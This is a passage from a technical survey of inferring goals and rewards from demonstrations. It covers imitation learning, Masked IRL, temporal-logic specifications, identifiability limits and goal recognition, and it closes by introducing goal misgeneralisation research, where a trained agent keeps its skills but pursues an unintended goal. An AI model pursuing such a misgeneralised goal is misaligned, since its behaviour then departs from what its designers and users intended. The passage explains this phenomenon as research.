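The simplest way to combine goals and demonstrations is goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the person's action from the state and the goal. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robot manipulation, calls it the most direct approach, and *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a variant. But a policy trained only to copy the person's actions cannot improve on them.

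In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) wanted to use demonstrations to speed up learning without limiting what the agent could eventually do. Relabelling is slow when the task has a bottleneck, such as a doorway between two rooms or a successful grasp, because the agent rarely gets through one by chance. A few demonstrations can show the agent how.

Their method trains a discriminator D(s,a,g) to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the agent's, given the goal. The agent's reward is

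(1 − δ) × [1 if it reaches the goal, otherwise 0] + δ log D(s,a,g),

where δ is the weight on imitation. The agent relabels its own attempts as before, and it also relabels the demonstrations. A trajectory that passes through a doorway on its way to a table also shows how to get to the doorway, so 20 demonstrations provide examples for many more than 20 goals.

The experiments tested the combined method on four simulated tasks, from moving between rooms to stacking blocks, and measured the share of possible goals that the agent could reach. With relabelling alone, the agent learned very slowly but would eventually have matched the combined method's performance. With the discriminator alone, it learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, because nothing rewarded it for reaching goals far from those in the demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore made learning faster, and the goals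 allowed the agent to outperform the demonstrator.

The combination also worked when the demonstrations were poor. In three of the four tasks, the researchers replaced 40 to 50 per cent of the expert's actions with random ones and added noise to the rest. Behaviour cloning then gave hardly any improvement over relabelling alone, while the methods with a discriminator still benefited from the demonstrations. Ding and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can reward any move in the right direction, whereas cloning tries to reproduce each action exactly. Their method can also compare successive states instead of observing actions, so a person can demonstrate a task by moving the robot's arm by hand.

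However, relabelling the demonstrations assumes that the demonstrator takes nearly the fastest route to each goal, and someone who goes round the laptop does not. Whether the robot keeps to the detour depends on δ. If D is 0.5 for steps that look like the person's and 0.01 for the two middle steps over the laptop, then, ignoring the rest for the moment, with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the value Ding and colleagues started with, the direct route totals −0.32 and the detour 0.15, so the robot goes round. If δ falls to 0.01, the direct route totals 0.56 and the detour 0.49, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop.

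Ding and colleagues suggest gradually reducing δ so that imitation doesn't hold the agent back, although they found this unnecessary in their tests. When the only aim is to arrive quickly, reducing δ removes the demonstrator's mistakes, but here it would also remove the detour. A higher δ would protect the laptop, but the discriminator would also penalise the robot for not stopping where the person always stopped to rest.

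## Robots given instructions or formal task descriptions with demonstrations

The person carrying the coffee could have protected the laptop by saying "Stay away from my laptop". But people often leave words out. If the person says only "Stay away", the robot has to work out what to stay away from.

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) study a robot arm that carries a mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person standing beside it. If a demonstrator steers the mug around the laptop and towards the person, a learner could conclude that the mug should avoid the laptop, stay near the person, or follow a curved path. The instruction "Stay away" is also ambiguous, but avoiding the laptop is the only explanation that fits both the instruction and the demonstration.

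### From an instruction to a mask

The state consists of 19 numbers. Twelve describe the position and rotation of the robot's gripper, three give the person's position, three give the laptop's position, and one gives the table's height. With only a few demonstrations, a learner can easily find a reward that fits them but depends on the wrong numbers.

Hwang and colleagues therefore give the instruction and a description of the scene to a language model, GPT-4o. The model produces a mask with a 1 for each number that matters to the instruction and a 0 for each one that doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", the mask should keep only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

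A mask restricts which features the reward can use but doesn't set their weights. "Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" have the same mask, so the mask alone can't tell the learner whether to reward or penalize closeness. The learner can infer this from the demonstrations and from the instruction's wording, which the reward network takes as a further, encoded input. Including the instruction as an input also lets one network learn many people's preferences.

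The simplest way to use a mask is to set the excluded numbers to zero, which Hwang and colleagues call explicit masking. Their own method leaves the numbers in place and trains the reward to ignore them. It adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one excluded number at a time and measures how much the reward changes. The full training loss is

L_IRL + λ E[ Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾|ℓ) − r(s|ℓ)| ],

where the sum runs over the states s in a demonstration and the numbers j in each state. L_IRL is the usual maximum-entropy loss, m_j is the mask's entry for number j, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to that number, and ℓ is the instruction. If the reward is linear and has a weight of v on an excluded number, the noise changes the reward by 0.5|v| on average. The second term therefore pushes v towards zero, more strongly the larger λ is.

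This can make the method more robust to errors in the mask. Suppose a person chooses ten times between two equally short routes and avoids the laptop every time, but the language model has excluded the laptop by mistake. If w is the penalty for passing over the laptop, the maximum-entropy loss is 10 log(1 + e⁻ʷ). If the masking term adds w to this, the total is lowest when w is about 2.2, and the robot avoids the laptop on 90 per cent of trips. With explicit masking, the robot passes over the laptop half the time because it has no information about it. However, if the masking term adds 5w or more, the best value of w is zero and the method does no better than explicit masking.

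### Clarifying "Stay away"

When the instruction is vague, Hwang and colleagues first ask another language model, GPT-5, to complete it. They give the model the scene, the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points, and ask for a fuller instruction that would explain why the demonstrator departed from that path. If the mug stayed further from the table than necessary, the model returns "Stay away from the table". If the mug avoided two objects, the model returns two instructions, and the learner trains on both.

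The reasoning resembles the inference from the rocket pilot's slow flight and has the same weakness. If the demonstrator swung the arm wide because a joint was stiff, the model would still search for an object to explain the detour. The researchers' prompt also helps the model considerably, since it lists the objects the person might mean and includes advice, for example to consider only horizontal distance from something as bulky as a person.

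### Tests with the robot arm

The simulated preferences concerned five features: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. A simulated user could want more of each feature, want less of it or not care, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the user who cares about none of them. The researchers trained the reward on 40 preferences and fine-tuned it on 30 others. They then measured how often it scored the better of two new trajectories higher, with the objects in new positions.

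Masked IRL did at least as well as a network that received the instruction without a mask, whether users cared about few features or many. The network without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach comparable performance, and explicit masking needed up to 33 per cent more. Explicit masking worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o, especially when there were many demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues think this is because the learner could not use relevant numbers that the mask had wrongly removed.

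The test of vague instructions used six simple preferences, each for being close to or far from one of three objects. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's answers included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. In the table, precision is the share of numbers kept by the mask that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask keeps.

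| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Clarification mainly stopped the mask from keeping irrelevant numbers. Hwang and colleagues write that clarification improved every measure, but recall fell slightly, by about as much as chance could explain. Leaving out relevant numbers, which lowers recall, is a more serious problem than keeping irrelevant ones, because training then pushes the reward to ignore something the person cares about.

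When Masked IRL received clarified instructions, its average success at picking the better trajectory on new preferences was 21.4 per cent higher than the success of a network without a mask that received the vague instructions. But the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate set of answers. They could identify that set only because they knew the true preferences, which a robot in someone's home would not know.

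For the physical robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward to choose the best of a set of test trajectories for a new preference. With GPT-4o's masks, the gap between the choices and the true best was 44.8 per cent smaller than for the network without a mask. With perfect masks it was 59.4 per cent smaller, so errors in the masks reduced the method's advantage. The learned rewards also changed less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant numbers, but this is weaker evidence because the training loss penalises such changes.

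### Stating part of the task as a formula

Designers can avoid vague instructions by using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what happens over time. Its operators include G for "always" and F for "eventually", so G ¬trap means that the robot never enters a trap. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) combine such formulas with demonstrations in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*. They point out that a task such as reaching a place and returning home without leaving the road is hard to express as a reward on individual states, because the right action depends on where the robot has already been.

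Their learner also sees less than the expert. In one test, a robot must leave a 14-cell maze but senses only the walls next to it, so six of the corridor cells look identical. An expert who can see the whole maze knows which way to turn, but the robot can't simply copy the turns because it can't tell those six cells apart.

The learner uses maximum-entropy IRL, but its policy must satisfy the formula with at least a given probability. In the maze, the robot must avoid the traps with probability at least 0.9. The formula limits which policies the learner can choose and is not a term in the reward.

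To calculate that probability, the algorithm combines the maze with an automaton, a machine whose state records how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot satisfies the formula by reaching certain states of the combined system. The algorithm counts visits to those states without discounting later ones, because a rule matters equally throughout a journey.

Djeumou and colleagues gave the learner ten expert trajectories in each of six simulated tasks.

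| Task | What the formula required | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a maze | Never enter a trap | The expert's better view did almost no harm |
| Collect a valuable rock | Eventually reach an exit | The expert's better view did less harm |
| Cross a grid | Hit no obstacle before the exit | The expert's better view did less harm |
| Evade a faster player | Reach the destination | More reward and less random behaviour |
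| Intercept a player | Eventually catch the player | Nothing |
| Avoid two patrols | Stay undetected until the exit | The robot learned the task only with the formula |

In the maze, a learner with neither the formula nor memory earned 57 per cent less when it learned from an expert who could see everything than when it learned from one with the robot's limited view. Memory reduced the loss to 18 per cent. The reward already had a feature for traps, so the learner could in principle have penalised them heavily without the formula. It probably needed the formula partly because an expert who can see the traps avoids them without much caution, whereas a robot that can't see them has to be more careful.

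In the harder task with two patrols, the robot without the formula learned to avoid the patrols but not to head for the exit. It stood still until it sensed a patrol nearby and lost reward at every step. When the robot had to intercept a player, the formula did not help, because the reward features could already express the same rule.

The algorithm has no step for revising a mistaken formula. It also requires a model of how the environment responds to actions and what the robot will sense in each state. A later version, *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), also relies on formulas to make better use of the data, but describes them as only partly making up for the robot's poorer view compared with the expert's.

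### How moving a charger can change the task

Other researchers infer the formula itself from demonstrations. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) argue that formulas carry over to new environments better than rewards do. In their example, a robot must reach a charging tile without touching lava. They used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward that produced the right behaviour on the original map. When they removed one charging tile, the robot went through the lava under the same reward.

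To reproduce the problem with round numbers, suppose charging is worth 10, touching lava is worth −5, and the discount factor is 0.69, as in their example. One charger is three steps to the left. Another is three steps to the right, but the second step is on lava, and the route that avoids the lava takes nine steps.

| Route | Discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Left charger, 3 steps | 3.29 |
| Right charger through the lava, 3 steps | 0.90 |
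| Right charger by the long way round, 9 steps | 0.35 |

The robot goes left. If someone removes the left charger, the best remaining route goes through the lava. The reward values are the same on both maps, but they amount to "charge without touching lava" on the first and "charge quickly, even through lava" on the second. In a later paper, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) add that a change in transition probabilities can have the same effect.

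A larger penalty would have prevented this, and one of 6.9 or more would keep the robot out of this lava however long the detour was. But a perfect demonstrator on the first map would go left with any penalty above zero, so the learner could not infer from the demonstrations that 5 was too low. The formula G ¬lava allows no trade-off, so, like the ban on the lawn, it suits prohibitions but not dislikes.

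Formulas are also easier to combine than rewards. If a robot adds two rewards, its behaviour depends on their relative scales, whereas a trajectory satisfies the conjunction of two formulas only if it satisfies each one. However, a formula cannot directly express a goal such as running as fast as possible.

### Inferring a missing rule

To infer a formula, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare the demonstrator with someone acting at random. Let q be the share of the N demonstrations that satisfy a candidate formula, and p the probability that random actions would satisfy it. The method excludes formulas for which q is less than p and gives each of the others a score of

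exp( N [ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ] ).

If every demonstration satisfies the formula, the score is (1/p)ᴺ, where p is the probability that random actions satisfy it and N is the number of demonstrations. The student's walks led to the same kind of expression, with a known reward in place of random actions. With five demonstrations, a formula that random actions satisfy 20 per cent of the time scores 3,125, and one they satisfy half the time scores 32. If one demonstration violated the stricter formula, its score would fall to 64, which is still higher than the looser formula's score, so the method can tolerate a mistake by the demonstrator.

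In one experiment, the robot was given the rules that it had to charge and avoid lava, but not the rule that after stepping in water it had to visit a drying tile before charging. This missing rule depends on the robot's history, so a reward based only on the current tile can't express it. From five demonstrations and a list of 930 candidate rules, the algorithm found the right one in about 95 seconds.

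The method had to calculate p for only 172 of the candidates, because when the same demonstrations satisfy two rules and one is stricter, the stricter one always scores at least as high. This preference for stricter rules is also why the method, like constraint inference, needs a restricted list of candidates.

The score depends only on whether trajectories satisfy the rule, not on how a demonstrator would plan to satisfy it. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts maximum causal entropy IRL to formulas and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with episode length instead of exponentially.

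The 2021 method searches an infinite set of automata. In its main example, a robot slips into water, detours to a drying tile and then continues, but the recording stops before it reaches a charger. The algorithm starts with a guess at the task, such as charging without touching lava. It calculates how a robot with that task would probably act and looks for the point where the demonstration is most surprising. Here that point is the detour, because the robot could have gone straight from the water to a charger. The algorithm therefore labels the direct route a failure, looks for a simple automaton consistent with that label, and repeats these steps with the new guess.

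When the learner knew in advance that the task involved charging and avoiding lava, it found a probable automaton from this single unfinished demonstration in fewer than six rounds. Without that knowledge but with two complete demonstrations, it also learned the drying rule. The automata did not match the true task everywhere, partly because the robot could not show some of the differences on this map. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat this as a basic limit on demonstrations. It resembles the limit on Alice's tests, where she could learn nothing about lava from maps without it.

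A learner can ask questions to find out some of what the demonstrations don't show. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the learner proposes a sequence of subgoals, the demonstrator tries it, and the environment signals whether this completes the task. The learner builds an automaton from the answers, then learns a reward that depends on both the robot's state and its progress through the automaton. In navigation tasks with complicated sequences, the resulting policy was at least nine times as likely to finish as policies from the other IRL methods tested. The method requires an environment that can detect success, even though the learner hasn't been told what counts as success.

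### Asking which arrangement the person meant

A learner can also ask about the final scene. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) considers a robot that watches a single demonstration of a person moving shapes on a flat surface. If a triangle ends up between a circle and a square, the person may have wanted it to the right of the circle and to the left of the square, or close to both, or only close to the square. These goals lead to different arrangements when the shapes start in other positions.

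The Graph-based Equivalence Mappings method represents the goal as a graph whose edges link the pairs of objects that matter. The total reward is the average of a learned reward for each linked pair. Each pair can also have invariances, which are changes that leave its reward the same. For example, rotating a circle around a triangle doesn't change the reward if only the distance between them matters, and neither does moving them further apart if only the direction matters.

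The learner starts with adversarial IRL and links every pair of objects. It then repeats four steps:

1. It proposes a simpler goal by removing a link or adding an invariance.
2. It retrains the reward to fit the proposal.
3. It creates an arrangement that scores well under the new reward and badly under the old one.
4. It asks the person whether this arrangement would be acceptable.

For example, the learner might move the square far away and rotate the triangle around the circle. If the person accepts the result, neither the square nor the triangle's direction from the circle matters. If the person rejects it, the learner can't tell which change was wrong, so it discards the proposal and tries another.

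The learner can apply the invariances to each accepted answer to generate many other arrangements with the same reward. In eight simulated tasks, the reward learned from the demonstration alone failed when the objects started in new positions, while asking questions led to much better results. ReQueST, an existing method that also asks about states but does not look for links or invariances, failed to learn a reward that generalised on any of the eight tasks.

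Netanyahu and colleagues also tried a ninth task with three people, who each answered 30 questions. The method correctly inferred that only the distance between two circles mattered. Each question took about a minute because the learner had to retrain, so the method would be slow for a table with many objects. The researchers suggest that a spoken description of the task could narrow the search. The method represents only relationships between pairs of objects, so it can't directly express a goal such as putting three objects in a straight line.

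### When showing works better than telling

Language helps only if the listener can connect the words to what they see. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers et al., 2020) studied this with human teachers and learners. Some teachers demonstrated which objects were valuable, and others explained it in a chat. The study also varied how much of the teacher's view the learner shared.

Demonstrations were more robust than chat messages to differences in what the teacher and learner could see. Teachers who demonstrated behaved much the same in both conditions, while those who used the chat had to describe things very differently. "Pink circles" is a poor description of the valuable objects for a learner who can't see colours, but that learner can still watch which ones the teacher collects. A robot whose camera can't distinguish the laptop from a tray would have the same trouble with "Stay away from my laptop".

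When language worked, it conveyed more precise information. But even teachers who shared the learner's full view often named the most valuable objects right away and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Sumers and colleagues explain that a teacher who talks has to guess what the learner doesn't know, whereas one who does the task leaves the learner to work out the reasons. Demonstrators who know they are teaching can make those reasons easier to infer, as participants in Ho and colleagues' study did by walking back and forth over safe tiles.

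In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), artificial agents developed their own ways of teaching each other through messages or demonstrations. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and messages on hard ones. Messages also worked better when the teacher was bad at the task, and learners who relied on demonstrations failed when they had little data. These results are consistent with those from people, because a teacher can describe a good route without being able to follow it. The description is useful only if the learner can recognise the things it mentions.

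## Demonstrators who make mistakes

The person who carried the coffee stopped halfway to rest a tired hand, and a learner that assumed perfect planning inferred that the stop was worth at least 3. The maximum-entropy model allows for mistakes, but only random ones that become rarer the more reward they lose. People also repeat the same mistakes. To infer what such a person wants, a learner has to know how well the person pursues it, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the learner cannot determine both from behaviour alone.

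### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The learner observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R). To exclude problems caused by limited data, they assume the learner knows this policy perfectly in every state.

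Any reward function R can then explain the behaviour, because there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Here are five explanations of the behaviour of the person with the coffee.

| Planner | Reward | A robot that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well, but stops to rest a tired hand | −1 per step, −10 for crossing the laptop | Goes round without stopping |
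| Plans perfectly | The same, plus 4 for the stop | Goes round and stops |
| The first planner in reverse | +1 per step, +10 for crossing the laptop | Dawdles over the laptop |
| Makes these moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Could do anything |
| Takes the action that pays most right now | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Copies the person exactly |

The third row works for any planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R explain the behaviour, so do −p and −R, because the two minus signs cancel.

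A second environment does not help here, because the reversed pair predicts the same choices as the original pair in every environment. It helped with the engine owner because we assumed that the owner followed the maximum-entropy rule in both environments.

Because R and −R both fit the demonstrator's behaviour, the robot can have large regret whatever it does. Measuring all totals under R, its regret if R is correct is the highest possible total minus its own total, and its regret if −R is correct is its own total minus the lowest possible total. These two regrets add up to the gap between the highest and lowest totals, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

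### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. A program for any pair that fits the behaviour also gives us the policy, since we only have to run the planner on the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
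2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into the pair in the fourth row of the table, or the one in the fifth. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into its reverse, so the reverse is about as simple as the original.

The argument depends on the programming language. It applies to languages that can briefly express operations like "take the maximum" or "reverse the sign", but in a contrived language, the right pair could have the one-character program "0".

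Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change their mind if the questions come in a different order. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about complexity as a conjecture, but the third step does not depend on it. Even if the right pair were the simplest of all, a learner that relied on simplicity would have almost no reason to prefer that pair to its exact opposite.

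Several people suggested different measures of simplicity. One was to count running time as well as program length, because the planner in the fifth row has to try every action. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a slightly longer program can detect this kind of reward and skip the search, and that the fourth row needs no search anyway. Another was to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes these pairs, but a learner could still meet the requirement by using the fourth row in half of the states and the fifth row in the others.

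A more promising reply is that biases may be sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power. If so, we could work out which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could work in theory but would be extremely difficult in practice. They also consider one of its assumptions, that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, certainly false.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that behavior alone cannot separate a demonstrator's aims from their mistakes. The most obvious objection is that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The paper takes this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. It calls these normative assumptions, and suggests that a small number of them might let a learner infer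 the rest.

### Whether a partial goal is enough

A partial goal is a normative assumption in this sense if the agent accepts it as true, but it may not be strong enough by itself. Suppose the driver with two roads tells the passenger that each minute lowers the reward by 0.2. That excludes a driver who cares about nothing and the sensible driver's exact reverse, who would enjoy every minute in traffic. But it doesn't exclude a driver who minds both minutes and tolls and tends to take the worse road. For that driver, a 73 per cent share for the bridge means 10m − 3t = −1, so each dollar lowers the reward by 1, not 0.33.

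The passenger can tell these two drivers apart on days without tolls, when only the minutes matter and the passenger knows that they make the bridge better by 2. The sensible driver would take the bridge on 88 per cent of such days and the contrary one on 12 per cent. When the stated terms cover everything at stake, the learner can infer the planner from behaviour and then use it to infer the unstated terms elsewhere. This also assumes that the driver chooses in the same way when there is a toll.

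The agent must also treat the statement differently from other behaviour. People's statements are part of their policy, so an agent that tried to explain them without prior assumptions would have to consider a driver who always says the opposite of the truth.

Learning the planner is hard even with extra assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite experiments from 2019 in which Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

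### A price for a life

Armstrong's example of the price of a life, from *Goal completion: algorithm ideas*, shows how a stated goal can help with random mistakes. People are inconsistent about how much they will spend to prevent a death. Suppose a city's decisions imply prices of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 12 million dollars. An agent could average these to get $7 million, or overfit by inventing a different price for each kind of danger. If people have told it that the price is $5.8 million, it can use that figure and treat the differences as noise. It would then reject a guard rail that costs $6.5 million for each life saved, which an agent using the average would build.

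The same reasoning goes wrong if the stated price is wrong. Suppose officials value saving a child at 9 million, but the agent has not been told. They consider safer school crossings that cost 8 million per life saved and approve 73 per cent of them, as the maximum-entropy model predicts when σ is 1 million. An agent that believes the price is 5.8 million expects them to approve only 10 per cent. It could explain more approvals by assuming more noise, but at that price officials would approve fewer than half of the projects at any noise level. The best fit is therefore unlimited noise, which implies that officials approve projects at random, half the time. The agent would then ignore anything else it could learn from those decisions.

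The system would do better to treat the price of 5.8 million as strong evidence that could still be wrong. Suppose it assumes that this figure is accurate to within about 1 million, and that a single decision reveals the officials' price to within about 3 million. One decision that implies 9 million then moves its estimate to 6.1 million, while 25 decisions that average 9 million move it to 8.2 million. Random errors tend to cancel over many decisions, so a gap that remains in the average is more likely to reflect a real preference.

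The agent would see the same 25 decisions if officials were biased and spent more on school crossings because newspapers cover those accidents more. In another post about the rocket, *Goal completion: noise, errors, bias, prejudice, preference and complexity*, Armstrong distinguishes noise, where the rocket does not do what the pilot chose, from an error, where the pilot chooses the wrong action, and from a bias, where the pilot follows a wrong plan.

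In Armstrong's example of noise, the engine delivers one unit of acceleration too few 5 per cent of the time. A pilot who could have braked by 2 instead brakes by 1 twice. Either the pilot dislikes hard braking or the engine fell short. If the agent initially considers an engine shortfall 100 times as likely as the dislike, one such flight reduces the odds to about 5 to 1, and a second makes the dislike almost 4 times as likely as a shortfall. Armstrong worries that a strong preference for simple explanations would lead the agent to underestimate how complex people's wishes are. He suggests penalising additional preferences that are relevant to the situation only when there are unreasonably many.

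To recognise a bias, the agent has to see what happens after a mistake. An overconfident pilot keeps accelerating as if the engine always worked perfectly, and then has to move back and forth to dock. When the engine does work perfectly, the pilot docks without these manoeuvres, which suggests that the pilot was not making them out of preference. A pilot who had pressed the wrong button by accident would instead try to undo the action on the next turn.

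Armstrong's hardest case is a pilot who unconsciously accelerates harder when Wagner is playing. The agent could offer to tell the pilot in advance, for a small price, what music will play during the flight. A pilot who wanted to fly faster when Wagner is playing would need this information to plan the trip, while one with an unconscious habit would not be interested. All of these tests assume that the pilot is basically competent and has fairly simple goals. That is reasonable to assume about pilots, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the agent could not have learned it from the flights.

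### A slightly wrong model of the demonstrator

In practice, researchers choose a simple model of the demonstrator and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate ask whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For the most common models, they derive exact conditions on how far the demonstrator's behaviour can differ from the model before the inferences become faulty. They expect some difference to remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

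The examples of the driver and the bus company show that the effect of an error depends on which part of the model is wrong. Suppose the passenger assumes that the noise σ is 1 when it is really 2. Without any stated weight, the passenger infers penalties that are all half their true size, which doesn't change which road is best. But if the driver has said that the penalty for a minute is 0.2, the unit is fixed, and the passenger infers from 2 − 3t = σ that the penalty for a dollar is 0.33, when the driver doesn't mind tolls at all. The mistake is now harmful, even though the stated partial goal is true. The passenger could detect this mistake too from toll-free days, because a driver with a σ of 2 would take the bridge on only 73 per cent of them.

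A partial goal can also protect against a wrong assumption. Suppose the analyst of the bus company knows that replacing an engine is worth 0 but assumes a discount factor of 0.8 when it is really 0.9. The inferred reward for keeping a low-mileage engine is then 3.48 instead of 3.65. If mileage stopped rising, the analyst would predict that the owner replaces 3 per cent of low-mileage engines, when the true figure is 2.5 per cent.

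The same kind of error can be serious when rewards are far in the future. If someone with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger one in 50 steps, the larger reward is 1.65. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers that it is 13.

Other researchers have tried to make the models more realistic. Evans and colleagues studied IRL for people who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and Singh and colleagues studied it for people sensitive to risk. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021 confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

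### What people want and what they believe

A planner also includes the person's beliefs, which may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, a 1 in 990 chance if his cards are random. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and believe from the odds that she will win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. These two aims have exactly opposite rewards in this hand.

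If we could read Alice's mind like a computer program, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, though we would still have to know what each part of the program refers to. In practice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this test relies on many normative assumptions.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) addresses the problem for a different kind of data, in which people compare two short pieces of behaviour. Suppose a commuter watches two clips of a car driving towards her office for ten minutes. In one, the car takes a free coast road. In the other, it takes a motorway with a one-dollar toll. At the end of each clip, the car is ten minutes from the office. She prefers the motorway clip because she believes that roadworks further along the coast road will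 add half an hour, and doesn't know that they ended yesterday.

What a learner infers depends on what it thinks she is comparing.

| Model of her choice | What she compares | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | The rewards within each clip | She likes paying tolls |
| Cumulative advantage | How good the actions are, given correct beliefs about the rest of the trip | She likes paying tolls |
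| Bootstrapped return | The rewards within each clip plus her own estimate of what follows | A dollar bothers her less than 30 minutes |

Marklund and Van Roy favour the bootstrapped return. They state axioms about people's preferences and prove an "Alignment Theorem", which formalises how this model separates goals from beliefs for a general class of preferences. The learner recovers a suitable reward even if the person's beliefs are false. For example, if two clips are equally long and end in the same place, the commuter expects the same things to happen after both, whether she is right or wrong, so her choice depends only on what is in the clips.

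The model also works if people choose by the partial return. It works for the cumulative advantage too, if the person and the agent both have correct and consistent beliefs about the environment. But a learner that uses either of the other two models can infer the wrong reward from people who take their own expectations into account. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the axioms are assumptions about how people choose.

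### Recognising the goals of people with habits

Goal recognition means identifying which of several known goals a person is pursuing from the beginning of their trajectory. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a woman who may be walking to a grocery store in the north-east or to work in the south-east. She starts by walking east, which is on a shortest route to both. A recogniser that assumes only that she takes a shortest route can't tell which goal she has. But she always walks to the store through a park to the north, so she is probably going to work.

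Their method sorts earlier walks by destination and uses them to train a separate policy for each goal. It then infers a person's goal by finding the policy whose predicted steps best match the person's first steps. They trained the policies with behaviour cloning, adversarial IRL, and GAIL, which trains a policy to behave in ways that a classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrations. They compared these mainly with GRAQL, which learns by trial and error how to reach each goal and so assumes nearly optimal behaviour.

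The first test used a simulated grid with two goals and ten demonstrations for each goal. Several routes were equally short, but the walker always took the same one. After seeing 20 to 40 per cent of a trajectory, all three versions identified the goal perfectly in ten runs. GRAQL's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was between about 0.3 and 0.5, no better than guessing.

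In another test, the walker made pointless turns before every move. The table compares some of these results with those for a walker who took the shortest path.

| Walker | Goals | Share of path seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | Adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Pointless turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Pointless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
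| Shortest path | 4 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Learning from the walker's habits helped most when there were many goals and the walker was inefficient. When the walker was efficient, cloning from seven demonstrations per goal did worse than assuming efficiency. The scores for GRAQL and cloning also varied a lot between runs. GRAQL, for example, scored 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.26.

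Elhadad and colleagues programmed the habits and did not test the method on people or in environments that change. The method also needs a complete list of possible goals.

The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it uses earlier walks that someone has already labelled with their partial goals, and does not try to separate the planner from the reward. It can therefore predict that the woman will go through the park without determining whether she enjoys the park or has just never noticed the other route. That prediction is not enough to decide whether a robot fetching her groceries should go through the park as well.

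## Goals that fit the training environment and fail outside it

An agent that receives the true reward throughout training, instead of learning from a demonstrator, can still learn the wrong goal if that goal would have earned the same reward in every training episode. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this in experiments, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

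### A coin at the end of every level

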